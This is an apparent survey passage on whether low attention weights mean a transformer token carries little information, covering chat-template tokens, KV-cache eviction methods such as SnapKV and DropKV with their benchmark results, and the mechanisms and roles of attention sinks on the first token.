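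For punctuation, the evidence on weights and on content comes from different experiments. Oskin and Dangal and Shakya measured weights. Razzhigaev and colleagues and Chauhan and colleagues measured what punctuation contains, or what happens without it, but not how much attention it gets. None of them identified a comma with a small weight and then tested whether the model needed that comma's vector. Brauer and colleagues came closer by measuring both in the same model, but for dots and only for whole rows.

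### Chat-template markers

Template tokens can also hold information about a particular prompt. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that internal features linked to refusing a request are most active on the template tokens that end the prompt. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at the last of these tokens, so that vector can affect the reply even if no later token attends to it. BERT's [CLS] vector is similar because the classifier uses it directly.

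Deleting template tokens is a poor test of how much information they hold. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of training that turns a base model into a chat model relies on the template. Without these tokens, the model receives input in a format it didn't see during that training, so its behaviour might change because the format is unfamiliar rather than because the tokens held information it needed.

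Replacing the markers' vectors keeps the format intact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. They used Qwen-Image, where a language model encodes the user's prompt and a second transformer generates a picture from that encoding. Five template tokens follow the prompt. Replacing their encoded vectors with an average over 100 other prompts hardly changed the picture (median similarity to the original was 0.99), so the template tokens held little information about the prompt after encoding.

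Inside the second transformer, the same tokens took in the object's identity from the image positions, and later layers relied on them to maintain it. With short prompts, the five template tokens also got 19% of the attention from image positions, while all the words of the prompt together got 4.6%. This shows that a token can hold almost no information at one stage of a model and be important at the next, but it isn't an example of a low weight understating information, because the weights here were high.

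## What happens when tokens with low attention are deleted?

Engineers can shrink a language model's KV cache by evicting (deleting) the tokens that receive the least attention, then measure on benchmarks how much worse the model does. Eviction experiments therefore look at both a token's attention weight and the model's need for that token, which most of the experiments on filler and punctuation don't do. If low attention were a poor guide to which tokens a model needs, these methods should fail badly.

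Eviction is a harder test than deleting a single lightly attended token because it removes most of the text at once. Keeping 5% of a 128,000-token cache means deleting more than 120,000 tokens, whose small weights can add up. *BellowsKV* (2026) points out that the damage is also permanent, because no later query can attend to a deleted token.

In one respect, though, eviction is a milder test than removing a token from the text. If a method deletes a token after the model has processed the prompt, later tokens in the prompt have already attended to it, and any information from it remains in their keys and values.

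### The first methods

*H2O* (2023) adds up the attention each token has received so far. A few tokens, the "heavy hitters", have very high totals. Keeping only these and the most recent tokens made the cache much smaller without making OPT-30B perform worse.

A token's total attention can be low because the token is recent. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the 10th token can receive attention from 990 later positions, but the 990th can receive it from only 10. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) therefore divides each total by the time the token has spent in the cache.

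Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Scissorhands* that deletion might be safe because only tokens with a substantial influence at some earlier step will have a significant influence later. They call this the persistence of importance hypothesis. To test it, they split texts in half and counted a token as important if it received more than an average share of attention. In most layers of the OPT models they tested, over 95% of the first-half tokens that were important to the second half had already been important within the first half, though the share was lower in the later layers. The important tokens made up much less than the whole first half, so this overlap isn't trivial.

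One method counts how often each token's attention weight has recently been below average and deletes the tokens with the highest counts from the cache. This reduced the cache's memory use by up to a factor of five without lowering the quality of the model's output.

The hypothesis is about influence, but the test used attention weight to measure influence. The test shows that past attention predicts future attention, but not whether tokens with low attention matter. To find that out, we need to measure how well models perform after we delete those tokens.

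SnapKV (2024) deletes tokens only once, after the model has read the prompt. As *SelKV* (2026) describes it, each head scores the earlier tokens by the attention they get from the last few positions in the prompt, called the observation window. SnapKV then smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so tokens near a high-scoring one are also more likely to be kept.

### How much can a model lose?

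Zhang and colleagues compared SnapKV with their own method, DropKV, which also uses value vectors. They tested both methods on RULER and LongBench. RULER consists of synthetic tasks, many of which require the model to find facts planted in a long text (here 128,000 tokens). LongBench includes question answering, summarisation and programming. The table shows each method's average score out of 100 when it keeps 5% or 10% of the cache.

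| Benchmark | Model | Full cache | SnapKV, 5% | DropKV, 5% | SnapKV, 10% | DropKV, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 79.6 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 85.3 |
| | Mistral-7B-512K | 89.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 86.7 |
| LongBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 46.5 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
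| | Mistral-7B-512K | 40.2 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

With 95% of the cache deleted, models using SnapKV still achieved 87% to 94% of their full-cache scores. This is the best evidence for the low-weight inference, and a comparison with StreamingLLM strengthens it. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones regardless of attention. With 5% of the cache, it scored 17.0 on RULER with Llama, while SnapKV scored 79.6. On the three tasks that involve finding a single planted fact, StreamingLLM succeeded 4% to 5% of the time, about what we'd expect if it found the fact only when the fact was in the 5% it kept. Attention is a much better guide than position to which tokens these tasks require.

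The advantage may be smaller when a method deletes tokens repeatedly while the model is generating text. In that setting, *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) found that H2O and SnapKV scores worked about as well as a simple least-recently-used rule when certain positions were protected from deletion. If so, a good result in that setting mostly shows the value of the protected positions.

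Scores on some tasks fell much further than the averages. With 5% of its cache under SnapKV, Qwen still scored 100 on two of the three single-fact tasks, but its score on the third fell from 99.6 to 16.4. On a task with many competing facts, Mistral's score fell from 99.6 to 47.8. In these cases, the deleted low-attention tokens included some that the model needed.

Deleting tokens can also raise a score. On RULER's task of finding frequent words, Llama scored 73.4 with StreamingLLM and 61.9 with its full cache. An average can therefore stay the same because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Accuracy also doesn't measure answer length. *SkipKV* (2025) reports that reasoning models write longer answers when R-KV, another eviction method, compresses their cache.

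### Attention comes and goes

*Cache What Lasts* (2025) points out that these methods delete tokens based on attention weights, which depend on the current query, but a deletion affects every later prediction. A token that gets little attention now may be needed for a prediction 500 tokens later.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *G-KV*, looked for such changes in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as it solved competition maths problems. They divided the last 512 tokens of each answer into four windows and listed the earlier tokens that each window attended to most. The last window's list only partly overlapped with the others, and the overlap shrank as the lists got shorter. A method that keeps only the tokens the latest window attends to will therefore delete some that a later window would have used.

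When each list contained 55% of the tokens, the three earlier lists together included almost 95% of the tokens on the last one. Liao and colleagues take this to mean that a token receiving heavy attention has very probably received it before. But three random lists of that length would together include about 91% of all tokens, so the 95% figure is weak evidence by itself.

*LazyEviction* (2025) reports a similar pattern in maths word problems, where intermediate results and other tokens lose attention and later regain it. It finds this in over 90% of tokens, but its standard is loose because any gap of more than one step counts.

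The persistence hypothesis can still be true if attention is intermittent, because it requires only that an important token had high attention at some earlier step, which needn't be recent. Low recent attention therefore doesn't reliably show that a token is unimportant. Consistently low attention is better evidence, but the token could still become relevant for the first time later.

G-KV therefore gives each token a score that fades gradually:

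$$F_t=\max\left(0.8\,F_{t-1},\ \frac{S_t}{\max S_t}\right)$$

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the attention the token gets from the current window, divided by the highest such value in the same head. A token that once had the top score of 1 and then gets no attention still has a score of 0.33 after five rounds, so it outranks a token whose current score is 0.3. When the cache held only 512 tokens, adding this history to other methods improved them by 5% to 20%.

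Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LongFlow*, argue instead that the current query is enough to choose which tokens to delete. Their method multiplies each token's current weight by the size of its value vector and deletes the token with the lowest result. They report that deleting 80% of the cache barely changed accuracy on reasoning tasks.

Their argument relies on consecutive queries being very similar, so a token that hardly matters at this step will seldom matter at the next. That is little evidence about whether the model will need the token hundreds of steps later. They also found that SnapKV's performance on LongBench fell only slightly with a smaller observation window, but SnapKV compresses the prompt, and intermittent attention is most serious in long answers. LongFlow may avoid much of the damage because it deletes only one token at a time, the one with the lowest score in the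 whole cache. This is a stricter condition than having a low weight.

### Averages and near-duplicates

SnapKV combines the attention from several positions into one score. *Beyond Mean Attention* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) identifies two problems with using the mean as the score. First, the positions may disagree. A token with a weight of 0.08 from one position and zero from seven others has a mean of 0.01, the same as a token that gets 0.01 from all eight. Second, the tokens with the highest means are often near-duplicates, so they can fill a small cache while the method deletes other evidence.

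Xie and Zhu added a term for each problem:

$$\text{score}_i=\mu_i+\lambda_1\sigma_i+\lambda_2\,\text{corr}(i,S)$$

Here *μ* is the token's mean attention, *σ* measures how much that attention varies between positions, and the last term is the similarity between the token's key and the most similar key already in the kept set *S*. A negative *λ*<sub>2</sub> penalises duplicates. They tested the score on LongBench with a Mistral model that kept only 64 tokens per layer, about 1% of a typical prompt. They compared it with PyramidKV, which ranks tokens much as SnapKV does but keeps more of them in early layers.

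| What the score includes | Average score | Datasets improved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 33.31 | |
| Mean and disagreement | 33.50 | 8 |
| Mean and similarity | 34.57 | 13 |
| All three | 35.15 | 14 |

The coefficients for the last three rows were tuned separately for each dataset, on questions outside the test set. A fixed penalty on duplicates, without such tuning, scored 34.44. Most of the improvement came from the similarity term, and disagreement between positions helped little by itself.

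In a task where the model has to identify a passage, the best coefficients penalised similarity in early layers but rewarded it in the middle and late ones, raising the score from 60.6 to 70.2. Each result comes from a single run, and the test sets had only 50 to 250 questions, so small differences on one dataset mean little.

The similarity result shows a limit of ranking tokens by attention alone. The effect of deleting a token depends on which other tokens remain. Deleting a token with low mean attention may therefore do more damage than deleting one with high mean attention, if the first holds the only copy of a fact and the second is one of several near-copies.

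### Adding the value vectors

DropKV scores a token by squaring the length of the shift in the deletion formula and adding up the results for the last eight positions in the prompt:

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_{t}\left(\frac{p_j^{(t)}}{1-p_j^{(t)}}\right)^2\left\|a^{(t)}-v_j\right\|^2$$

As before, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the token's weight, *a* is the head's output and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the token's value vector. DropKV deletes the tokens with the lowest scores. It scores each token separately and ignores how the effects of several deletions combine. In small trials where Zhang and colleagues could check every possible set of deletions, the set DropKV chose typically shifted the output by at most 16% more than the best set did.

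With 5% of the cache, DropKV beat SnapKV by 2.4 to 7.7 points on RULER and by 1.1 to 1.6 on LongBench. It also recovered much of the score lost in SnapKV's worst failures. Qwen's score on the third single-fact task rose from 16.4 to 81.6, and Mistral's on the task with competing facts rose from 47.8 to 92.2.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to the value vectors. But DropKV also squares the attention weights, which SnapKV doesn't do. The two tokens whose mean weight was 0.01 have the same total weight, but the squared weights add up to 0.0064 for the token with all its attention from one position and 0.0008 for the other. If their value vectors are equally far from the output, DropKV gives the first token about eight times the score. Some of DropKV's advantage may therefore come from keeping tokens that matter a great deal to one position.

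Two other methods in the same comparison use value vectors without squaring the weights. CriticalKV chooses some tokens by attention alone and the rest by attention times the size of the value vector. With 5% of the cache, its RULER averages were within one point of SnapKV's for all three models. AnDPro multiplies the weight by a measure of how well the value vector matches the head's output. It beat SnapKV by 3.2 points with Qwen and 3.7 with Mistral, but only 0.1 with Llama. Value vectors probably help, but the gap between DropKV and SnapKV doesn't measure how much.

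### Importance through other tokens

A token that gets little direct attention can still matter if heavily attended tokens draw on it. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, try to detect this with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, and in their method, PRKV, attention weights take the place of links. The scores come from repeating one step:

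$$r_{k+1}=0.85\,r_k\,Q+0.15\,u$$

*Q* contains the links between tokens, and *u* gives extra weight to recent tokens. One version of PRKV uses the attention weights between tokens directly, and the other links tokens that receive attention from the same positions. Both versions then multiply each token's score by the length of its value vector.

Kim and Park compared PRKV with SnapKV and with Expected Attention, an earlier method that estimates how much attention each token will receive from future queries. The table shows average scores after deleting 90% of the cache, using the better version of PRKV for each row.

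| Benchmark | Model | Full cache | SnapKV | Expected Attention | PRKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B | 93.0 | 27.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 86.0 | 32.0 | 48.9 | 51.1 |
| LongBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 | 33.2 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 | 39.1 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 49.8 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 37.6 |

PRKV did far better than SnapKV on RULER, but Expected Attention, which doesn't follow links between tokens, achieved most of the same gain. PRKV beat it by only about one or two points. One reason may be that PRKV follows links within a single layer, while information in the model reaches one token and then moves on to another in a later layer.

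TOVA, which uses attention more simply than PRKV, sometimes scored higher. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes TOVA as a method that discards the tokens with the lowest attention values. On LongBench with Gemma, it scored 38.4, more than either version of PRKV. Results on long reasoning varied by test. On the maths problems in MATH-500, with a cache one eighth of the maximum answer length, the better version of PRKV got 52.4% right, the same as without compression, while TOVA got 34.8%. On the harder AIME25 problems, with the same reduction, TOVA got 36.7% and PRKV 23.3%, but AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the difference is four correct answers.

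SnapKV scored much higher in Zhang and colleagues' tests with texts of the same length, between 82 and 91 on RULER after deleting 90% of the cache. The models were different, and Zhang and colleagues averaged over 11 RULER tasks instead of 13, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. Another possible cause is when the deletion happens. If the question is already at the end of the prompt, the last few positions can attend to the tokens that answer it. If deletion happens before the model processes the question, those tokens may receive little attention and be lost.

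### Are special tokens among the deleted?

These results show that models can often do without most lightly attended tokens. But they are averages over whole tasks, and the methods delete tokens of every kind, so separators and template markers could still be exceptions. A direct test would compare the loss from deleting only lightly attended separators with the loss from deleting the same number of ordinary words with equally low weights.

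Many special tokens are never considered for deletion. According to *BellowsKV*, nearly all later methods exempt the first few positions and a window of recent tokens. This protects the beginning-of-sequence token and, in a chat prompt, can also protect the template markers just before the reply.

The smoothing step partly protects punctuation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, each token took the highest score among itself and the five tokens on either side, so a comma close to a heavily attended word stays in the cache however low its own weight is. SnapKV's good results show that models can often lose whole stretches of text with low attention, but not that they can lose the lightly attended commas in an important sentence.

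*KVpop* (2026) gives a rare breakdown, by token type, of what a learned method keeps and drops. In a piece of mathematical reasoning, the method dropped numbers more often than other tokens. More heads and layers kept the equals sign and words such as "Thus" and "multiplies". This suggests that tokens that organise a text can be worth keeping, but the evidence covers only the last 112 deletable tokens of a single sequence.

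Deletion methods can also keep useless tokens, such as padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. *SkipKV* reports that H2O and R-KV lost substantial accuracy when a model processed ten problems at once instead of one, particularly with small caches. It attributes the loss to padding tokens taking up cache space that could have held tokens from the problems.

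## Why do language models attend so heavily to a first token that says so little?

Most eviction methods never delete the first few tokens of a text, because language models break down without them. In many models, the first token is a beginning-of-sequence marker, which carries no information about the input. Yet it usually gets more attention than any other token.

### How much attention the first token gets

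Su and colleagues report that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues ran 170 prompts through three Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads above 0.8 |
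|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Barbero and colleagues also write that the start marker gets almost 80% of all attention in the 405B model, but the measurement they refer to is the share of heads that give the marker more than 80% of their attention. That share is 78.3%, which implies that the marker gets at least 63% of attention overall. For the 8B model, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the overall average directly and got 71%.

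Su and colleagues define an attention sink as a token that receives heavy attention but carries little information. The definition already requires a sink to carry little information, so calling a token a sink isn't evidence that it does. For a fixed start marker, the independent evidence is that its vectors are the same whatever text follows.

### Deleting the first tokens

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" along with StreamingLLM, a method for generating very long texts with a fixed amount of memory. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache, works until the first tokens drop out, and then the model's predictions collapse. With a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity reached 5,158, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random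 among 5,158 tokens.

Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 solved the problem, but keeping only the first one or two did not fully solve it. Xiao and colleagues then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity recovered to a comparable level. The model needed tokens in those positions, but, like the start marker in the invented film-review classifier, they didn't have to carry any information about the text.

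Deleting the sink does damage partly because the softmax redistributes its weight to the remaining tokens. If the sink had a weight of 0.7, every other weight in the head grows by a factor of 3.3.

Barbero and colleagues tested whether a model needs a start marker by training small models (120 million parameters) with and without one fixed in the first position. The table shows the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, and the prediction loss, where lower is better.

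| Marker during training | Marker during testing | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | Present | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Removed | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None fixed at the start | None | 65.2% | 2.70 |

Removing the marker from a model that had always had one made its predictions much worse, raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 and the perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. But the model in the last row learned to use whatever token came first as its sink, and it predicted text as well as a model with the marker. A model therefore doesn't need the marker to perform well, but it comes to depend on the marker if it is always there during training.

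### How the first token becomes a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first token comes to attract so much attention in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention never mixes anything from later tokens into its vector. In the early layers, the model applies the same fixed transformation to the first token of every text.

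Next, one or two early layers add very large values to a few entries of the first token's vector. These values, called massive activations, come from the feed-forward step, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. In these layers, the step's output grows with the square of how closely its input matches a particular direction, and the fixed transformation moves the first token's vector towards that direction. In Llama 2 7B, the jump happens in the second layer. More than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary develop massive activations in the first position, but rarely elsewhere. Periods and line breaks are partial exceptions, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token must.

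The large values then stay in the residual stream, because later layers only add to it and their additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the large values by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

In between, the values make the first token's key almost constant. Before a head computes its keys, the model normalises each vector by dividing it by its length and multiplying by the square root of its number of entries. Suppose two different first tokens have the vectors (3000, −1000, 2, 1) and (3000, −1000, −5, 4). After normalisation, they are

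$$(1.897,\,-0.632,\,0.001,\,0.001)\quad\text{and}\quad(1.897,\,-0.632,\,-0.003,\,0.003).$$

The last two entries, where the tokens differed, have almost disappeared. Sun and colleagues found that after the jump, the vectors of tokens with massive activations point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. In many heads, the queries match the resulting key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, so the softmax gives the first token most of the weight whatever the text is about.

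Normalisation also matters for models without a start marker. Their first token is an ordinary word, and its vector depends on the text. But a head in the middle layers computes the token's value vector from the normalised vector, which contains very little information about which word it was.

Language models can attend heavily to the first token without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time.

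| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalisation of block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Entries squashed one by one instead of normalised | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate on each head, dependent on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

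In the second and third designs, the massive activations almost disappeared but the sinks remained. The models learned another way to give the first token a distinctive key.

GPT-2, an older model, forms the sink differently, based on the first token's position rather than its identity. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) analysed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, in which the first token received an average weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. When the researchers zeroed the first token's own vector and kept its position vector, the weight hardly changed (0.561). When they kept the token's own vector but replaced its position vector with the one for the second position, the weight fell to 0.017.

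The token's identity matters more in some other models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that when an end-of-sequence marker replaced one token in a text, the marker became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of cases in models with standard attention. A first token can still be a sink without this marker, however. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B's start marker, when moved to the 16th position, developed massive activations from layer 2 and became a sink from layer 3.

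Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component they identified in GPT-2 is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Models with different designs therefore develop sinks in different ways. This suggests that sinks are useful, though it doesn't show what for.

### The first token's value vector

A head can give the first token most of its weight without adding much to its output, because the token's value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measures the ratio of this vector's length to that of a typical value vector in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

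Cunningham and Muça Cirone estimated each token's share of a layer's attention output by measuring how far the token's contribution points in the direction of the total, then scaling the results to sum to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention but supplied only 14% of the output. The figures for the 3B model match these to three decimal places, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In the 1B model, the first token received 63% and supplied 24%.

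Attention weights are a particularly poor guide to the first token's contribution. In the 8B model, they explained 8% of the variance in contribution for the first token, compared with 45% for other tokens.

The first token's contribution is often large compared with those of other individual tokens. If its weight is 0.7 and its value vector is a fifth of the usual length, it contributes as much as an ordinary token with a weight of 0.14, and few tokens in a long text have a weight that high. Mudarisov and colleagues checked which token had the largest product of weight and value length at each position. The first token ranked highest most often in about 60% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% of those in Gemma-7B. In the other three models, the largest group of heads had no single token that regularly ranked highest.

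### A way for a head to do nothing

The most common explanation for attention sinks is that a head with nothing useful to add puts its attention where it has little effect. Clark and colleagues proposed this "no-op" explanation for BERT's attention to [SEP].

Barbero and colleagues describe a clear example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the sentence they examined, the start marker had the shortest value vector in that head and the apostrophe had the longest.

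*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a task of this kind can't be done without a sink. The text consists of a start marker, ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, except the start marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. For a model with a single attention layer, the proof shows that as the error approaches zero, the weight on the start marker must approach 1 at every position after the marker except the trigger.

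The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives substantial weight to an ordinary token at a position where it has to output zero. In a short enough text, no other token can cancel that token's contribution, so its value vector must be close to zero. Because the content is random, the same must be true of tokens with very different content. But then their value vectors no longer distinguish them, so the model can't compute the right average at the trigger. Only the start marker's value vector can be zero without affecting the average, because the average doesn't include its content.

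The proof depends on softmax. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that performs the task perfectly with no weight on the start marker. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. As predicted, when models were trained on 16-token texts, the softmax version put nearly all its weight on the marker at non-trigger positions, and the ReLU version put almost none there.

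For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink. The task is also much stricter than language modelling, which doesn't require any head to output exactly zero. The proof shows that softmax heads need a sink for one kind of behaviour, and some real heads behave similarly, but it doesn't show that a language model needs sinks to predict text well.

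Sun and colleagues' experiments with gates give more direct evidence for this explanation. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, so a head with nothing to add can reduce its output without a sink. When the gate depended on the current input, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and perplexity stayed the same. A fixed gate, which doesn't vary with the text, left most of the sinks in place. We'd expect both results if heads use the first token to switch their output on or off depending on the input.

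Gates don't always remove sinks so thoroughly. In the models that *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examined, gating reduced the attention on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but usually left the sink on the same token.

Another design gives each head a separate place to put unused weight. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learnable sink like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which adds an extra score to the softmax but has no value vector. The sink absorbed most of the weight that would otherwise go to the first token in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. If heads only needed somewhere to put their weight, the learnable sink should have been enough, so the first token may provide something that a sink without a value vector doesn't. It's also possible that those heads learned to use the first token and nothing in training pushed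 them to switch.

Softmax may not be the only cause of first-token effects. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token dominates in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention. However, Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models. Mamba has no ordinary attention weights, so a sink score there measures something different and doesn't contradict the proof.

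### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks protect information from being averaged away. Over many layers, repeated averaging can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart, a problem they call over-mixing. A sink slows this mixing by taking attention weight away from the other tokens.

Their mathematical argument concerns how much a small change to token *i* at the start can affect token *j* after *L* layers:

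$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(1)}\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)}$$

Here *v* is a token's vector in the residual stream, and *C* limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Each path is a route from *i* to *j* through the layers, and each *ᾱ* is the strength of one step: the attention weight summed over heads, plus a constant when a token passes on its own vector. If sinks take 90% of the weight in every head, the other weights shrink to about a tenth. A path that moves between ordinary tokens three times then becomes about 1,000 times weaker. Like Hahn's limit, the formula gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't measure how much mixing occurs.

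To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how much the vectors at other positions changed. Removing the start marker made the change spread much further and the attention maps smoother. But Gemma may depend on its marker, like their own small models, whose predictions collapsed without it. If so, some of the extra mixing could occur because the model no longer works properly.

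Under the over-mixing account, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The three Llama models fit the first prediction. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Hardly any sinks formed with texts of 128 tokens, but they became much more common as the length increased to 2,048.

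Sun and colleagues got a different result with their 7-billion-parameter models. They varied which positions in a text counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

Extending the maximum length had little effect on the sinks, but leaving out the early positions removed most of them. If sinks mainly protected long texts from over-mixing, a model trained only to predict late positions should need them most. Sun and colleagues conclude instead that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough to predict the next word.

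Besides text length, the two studies differ in model size, with one using models about 60 times larger than the other's. The sharpest contrast in Barbero and colleagues' results involves texts of 128 tokens, shorter than any that Sun and colleagues tried. Over-mixing may matter only in some conditions. Several of the larger models predicted text equally well with few sinks, so good predictions can't generally require protection against over-mixing, unless those models limited mixing in another way. An input-dependent gate could do this, because a head can't mix information between tokens when the gate keeps it from adding anything.

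### Shrinking the sink's value vector

Perplexity rose when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B, so the vector affects the model's predictions even though it is short and the same for every prompt. If a sink only needed to hold attention weight, its value vector could be zero without harm.

They attribute the effect to the vector's direction. Its average cosine similarity with the value vectors of other tokens is about −0.2, while those vectors average 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues also found negative similarities in their five models, with medians between −0.1 and −0.2.

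These angles look too small to matter, but the first token has a large weight and the others have small ones. Let *α* be the weight on the first token, *s* its value vector, and *w* the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The head's output is then

$$o=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)w.$$

Suppose the first token's value vector, *s*, has length 0.2 and the others have length 1, with the similarities that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured. The other vectors point in only partly similar directions, so their average, *w*, has length 0.45. If the first token has a weight of 0.75, the other tokens together add 0.11 to the output in their shared direction. The first token adds 0.07 in the opposite direction, cancelling 60% of that. Setting *s* to zero would make the output's component in the shared direction two and a half times as large.

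Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that this cancellation removes the noise that builds up from many irrelevant tokens with small weights. In the head they plotted, the shortest outputs pointed outside the range of directions typical of ordinary value vectors. When they zeroed the first token's value vector, those outputs moved into that range.

The cancellation also means that a head's output can be shortest when the first token gets less than all the weight. In the example, the output has length 0.20 at a weight of 1 and 0.14 at a weight of 0.75. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same pattern in real heads. It doesn't fit the simplest version of the no-op explanation, in which more weight on the sink always makes the output shorter.

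The rise in perplexity doesn't prove that the vector's purpose is to cancel noise. During training, later layers adapt to whatever the first token usually adds, so removing that contribution could make predictions worse whatever its purpose. A sharper test would remove only the part of the vector that opposes the other tokens. The diffusion models in *One Token Is Enough* also did well with a sink whose value vector was always zero, so a model can work without the subtraction, even though Llama-3.1-8B came to depend on it during training.

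### What the sink implies for other tokens

The start marker clearly shows that a token can have a high attention weight and carry little information. But everything above about sinks could be true even if every token with a low weight were uninformative.

Sinks affect how we should read low weights, because any weight on the first token is unavailable to the others. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how widely heads in Llama-3.1-8B spread their attention. With the first token included, the average entropy was 1.21 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about three tokens. Without it, the average was 2.61 nats, or about 14 tokens. Heads that seem to focus on a few tokens are often putting most of their weight on the first token and spreading the rest over many others.

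We can see which tokens a head selects by dividing each weight by the total weight outside the sink. If the first token has a weight of 0.96, a token with a weight of 0.02 gets half of the remaining attention. That token may be the one the head selects, although its contribution to the output is still small.

Less prominent sinks may be a problem for the inference that a token with low attention weight carries little information. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored tokens by several measures of importance and zeroed the value vectors of the lowest-scoring ones. Most models tolerated this well, but Qwen3-8B deteriorated early. They attribute this to Qwen3-8B having several sinks, some of which were scored as unimportant by most of the measures. If raw attention weight was one of those measures, these tokens had low weights but a large causal effect, though this wouldn't show that they held any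 information about the text.

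## When does a heavily attended token carry information?

A fixed start marker can't carry information about the text that follows it, however much attention it gets. But attention sinks also form later in a text or among image patches, where a token's vectors can depend on the input. On an attention map, a sink that supplies information to many positions looks the same as one that supplies none.

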